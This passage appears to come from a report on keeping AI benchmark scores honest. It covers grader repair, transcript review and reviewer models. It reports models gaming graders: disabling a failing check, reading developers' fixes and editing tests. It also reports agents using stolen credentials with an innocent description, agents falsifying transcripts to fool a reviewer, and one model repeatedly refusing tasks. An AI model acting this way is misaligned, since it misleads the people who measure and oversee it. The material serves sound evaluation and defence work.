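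Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fairly cheap model, carried out the attacks and repairs. The researchers then tested the graders with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read their code. KernelBench tests how well models write fast programs for graphics chips.

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
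| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result required an extra repair because the final grader produced by the loop rejected every honest solution in the test. To save computing time, the researchers had checked each repair only against a stored reference solution, which did not use a standard function that many honest solutions need. The repairs blocked that function, but the reference solution still passed. The researchers then had the repair model loosen the rules, which restored the honest pass rate without letting the attacks succeed again.

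On Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the honest pass rate still fell by 11 percentage points. One repaired grader rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method, because it compared an intermediate calculation with a reference. Some of the other lost passes may have been false, since an honest attempt can pass by mistake. But if most were real successes, the repairs removed some inflation and added deflation. An evaluator should have someone read the honest attempts that only the old grader passed.

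Evaluators sometimes have to redesign a task's test environment or drop the task. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment this leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion.

#### Do repairs hold against stronger models?

A single round of repairs often leaves a benchmark exploitable. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair all ten benchmarks, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the benchmarks had a hack rate less than half its original level. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. In the worst cases, the tested agent and the grader ran in the same process, and a patch to the code could not separate them.

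Three rounds brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on four benchmarks and to zero on two of those, WebArena and OSWorld. But Wang and colleagues chose these four because the first round had worked on them, so the results are weak evidence about the other six. BenchJack also ran on the same coding agent throughout, so it is unclear how a stronger attacker would do.

Zeng and colleagues tested stronger attackers. They first moved each grader to a separate environment and copied in a listed set of the agent's files to be graded. The list started broad, usually including the agent's working directory, but later repairs could narrow it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

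| Attempts that passed | Original grader | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks based on published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Repairs by a weaker model can therefore stop most attacks by a stronger one, with little harm to honest attempts, as long as the attacker can't read the grader. When the attacker can read it, nearly two thirds of attacks still work. The first two rounds of repair cut that rate by 19 percentage points, but the last five cut it by only four. A future model might work out the remaining weaknesses without seeing the code, so the low attack rate against a hidden grader may not last.

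Repeated attempts raise the risk less than they would if every task were equally vulnerable. At a uniform rate of 12.1%, three independent attempts would break 32% of the tasks, but Opus 5 broke 17.6%. The remaining weaknesses are therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, which an evaluator can find and remove.

A run counted as a successful attack only if GPT-5.6 Sol judged it to be cheating, so any cheating that Sol excused would make the repaired graders look safer than they are. The researchers also left out tasks that Luna couldn't solve, because the method needs honest solutions to check each repair, but the tasks that weaker models can't solve are often the ones that matter most in a test of dangerous capabilities.

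### Searching old transcripts for cheating

Reading transcripts after a test can reveal new routes to false success, beyond the known ones that repairs blocked beforehand. A transcript records a run, including the agent's messages, its commands and their results. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that uses language models to search them. It published the method and results in December 2025.

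CAISI used three reviewer models. Each received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric for the benchmark. The rubric listed known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and included a category for anything else. For each suspected case, the reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

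People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, and their corrections also improved the rubric. This protects against false accusations but not against missed cases, as CAISI acknowledges. Averaging the reviewers' scores could cause some misses. If one reviewer correctly gives a 9 but the other two give a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case falls below the cut-off.

CAISI divides the cases into two groups. In one, solution contamination, the agent gets information it shouldn't have. Besides the walkthroughs on Cybench, agents found one challenge's answer in a configuration file that someone had left accessible. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded newer versions of the software it was supposed to fix and read how the developers had fixed it. The tool found two such successes in 498 tasks.

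In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended work. The tool found five SWE-bench Verified tasks that o4-mini had passed this way. In one, o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failing check but disabled the check instead. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on the target server without using the specified vulnerability. More than one model exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault as much as the models.

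Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. Failed attempts still matter to an evaluator planning a longer search, because one may work under another prompt or after a software change.

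These counts don't allow a fair comparison between models, because CAISI had collected the records for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied by benchmark.

#### What CAISI recommends

CAISI advises evaluators to start with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't correct a case they never see. A simple rule might flag every internet search, or every success that differs from the intended solution. Cases where reviewer models disagree help show where the rubric is unclear. Evaluators should also keep the human labels to test later versions of the reviewer on the same cases.

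Information about the intended solution made CAISI's reviewers much more reliable. Without it, they often mistook unusual but valid solutions for cheating. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. The old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any further details of the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download and study the software's source code. The new instructions allow this, but say that an attempt fails if it doesn't use the specified vulnerability.

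CAISI also recommends closing the loopholes that a review finds. It now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents use the internet only to install software packages and visit approved websites. Other measures include using hidden tests and removing leftover files that contain solutions. However, an agent may score below its real ability if a restriction blocks a legitimate tool.

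Finally, CAISI asks evaluators to share transcripts, or at least their test settings and review methods. It learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. Scores from the two setups weren't comparable, and the benchmark's documentation was unclear about which setup was correct.

#### Reading the failures

Transcripts can also show that a low score is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 runs, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Staff first read some of the failed runs, then used software to measure the length and content of all the transcripts.

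One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly submitted its refusal as an answer, and used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate, so the institute could not say whether the model could do those tasks. Other models gave up partway and asked the user for help, which a change to the prompt might have fixed.

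A keyword search confirmed the outright refusals, but finding models that had quietly given up required a language model to label messages. The UK AI Security Institute calls this method rudimentary because the labeling model read one message at a time, without seeing the commands or the reasoning. The institute also treated the labels as accurate without validating them.

Some faults are easier to detect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that looks for commands the test system didn't recognize, which can reveal that a tool was missing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends using transcript scanners to check that tools stay available and that agents can't reach the answers.

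### When the reviewer is a language model

A reviewer model can make the same mistakes as an LLM judge. It also has to follow a much longer record, in which the agent may repeatedly justify its actions.

METR saw this while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze them. They found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

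In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to check the summary, its verdict was even further from the truth. It said the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

Sol also made simpler mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice some of the errors for a while. They tried to check the work by hand, but the agents had written over a thousand pages of reports and often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR believes a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the same investigation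 by hand in the time available.

The report gives no error rate for Sol, and most evaluations produce simpler transcripts. Better prompts also improved the results somewhat. But Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. A reviewer from a different model family would be less likely to share the tested model's assumptions, although the high correlation between judges' errors in panels suggests that this helps only partly.

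Better software can speed up transcript review. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that summarizes an agent's activities from a long transcript and links to the original messages, so a person can check doubtful claims. The summary may leave out the important event, so someone still needs to read parts of the transcript that the tool didn't highlight.

### Selecting for runs that pass review

A reviewer is most reliable when the search does not use its verdicts. If the evaluator counts detected cheating as failure during the search, the reviewer becomes part of the grader, and the search can select for cheating that the reviewer misses.

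Suppose that with prompt A, an agent solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on another 10%, and the reviewer catches 90% of the cheating. Prompt B asks the agent to explain each step confidently. The agent now solves 35% honestly and cheats successfully on another 12%, but its explanations sound so reasonable that the reviewer catches only 30% of the cheating.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
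|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 40% | 35% |
| Cheating that the reviewer misses | 1% | 8.4% |
| Reported score | 41% | 43.4% |
| Share of accepted passes that are false | 2% | 19% |

The search keeps prompt B, although its honest success rate is lower. An evaluator who had measured the reviewer's accuracy on runs from prompt A would think there was almost no cheating.

Waiting until the end to use the reviewer helps, but only if the evaluator doesn't keep going back to it. Suppose the top ten prompts all depend on cheating, and the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing the cheating each time. If the evaluator tries the next prompt whenever one fails review, there is an 89% chance that one of the ten will pass. The evaluator should therefore report how many candidates the reviewer rejected and have a person check the one that passed.

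A tested model can also try to mislead the reviewer. The ExploitGym agents expected a model to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found some falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but METR notes that a sufficiently successful alteration might leave no trace in a transcript. In an earlier evaluation, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. METR warned then that a future model that shows less misconduct might only have become better at avoiding detection. Storing logs where the agent can't reach them would protect the record, but the reviewer could still misinterpret it.

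The evaluator can test the reviewer with impossible tasks, because any pass the reviewer accepts on one is a miss. If the winning prompt produces 40 passes on impossible tasks and the reviewer accepts 10 of them, its miss rate on those runs is 25%. The evaluator should use runs from the winning prompt, because examples of cheating written by people, or collected before the search, may be easier to spot than those the search kept.
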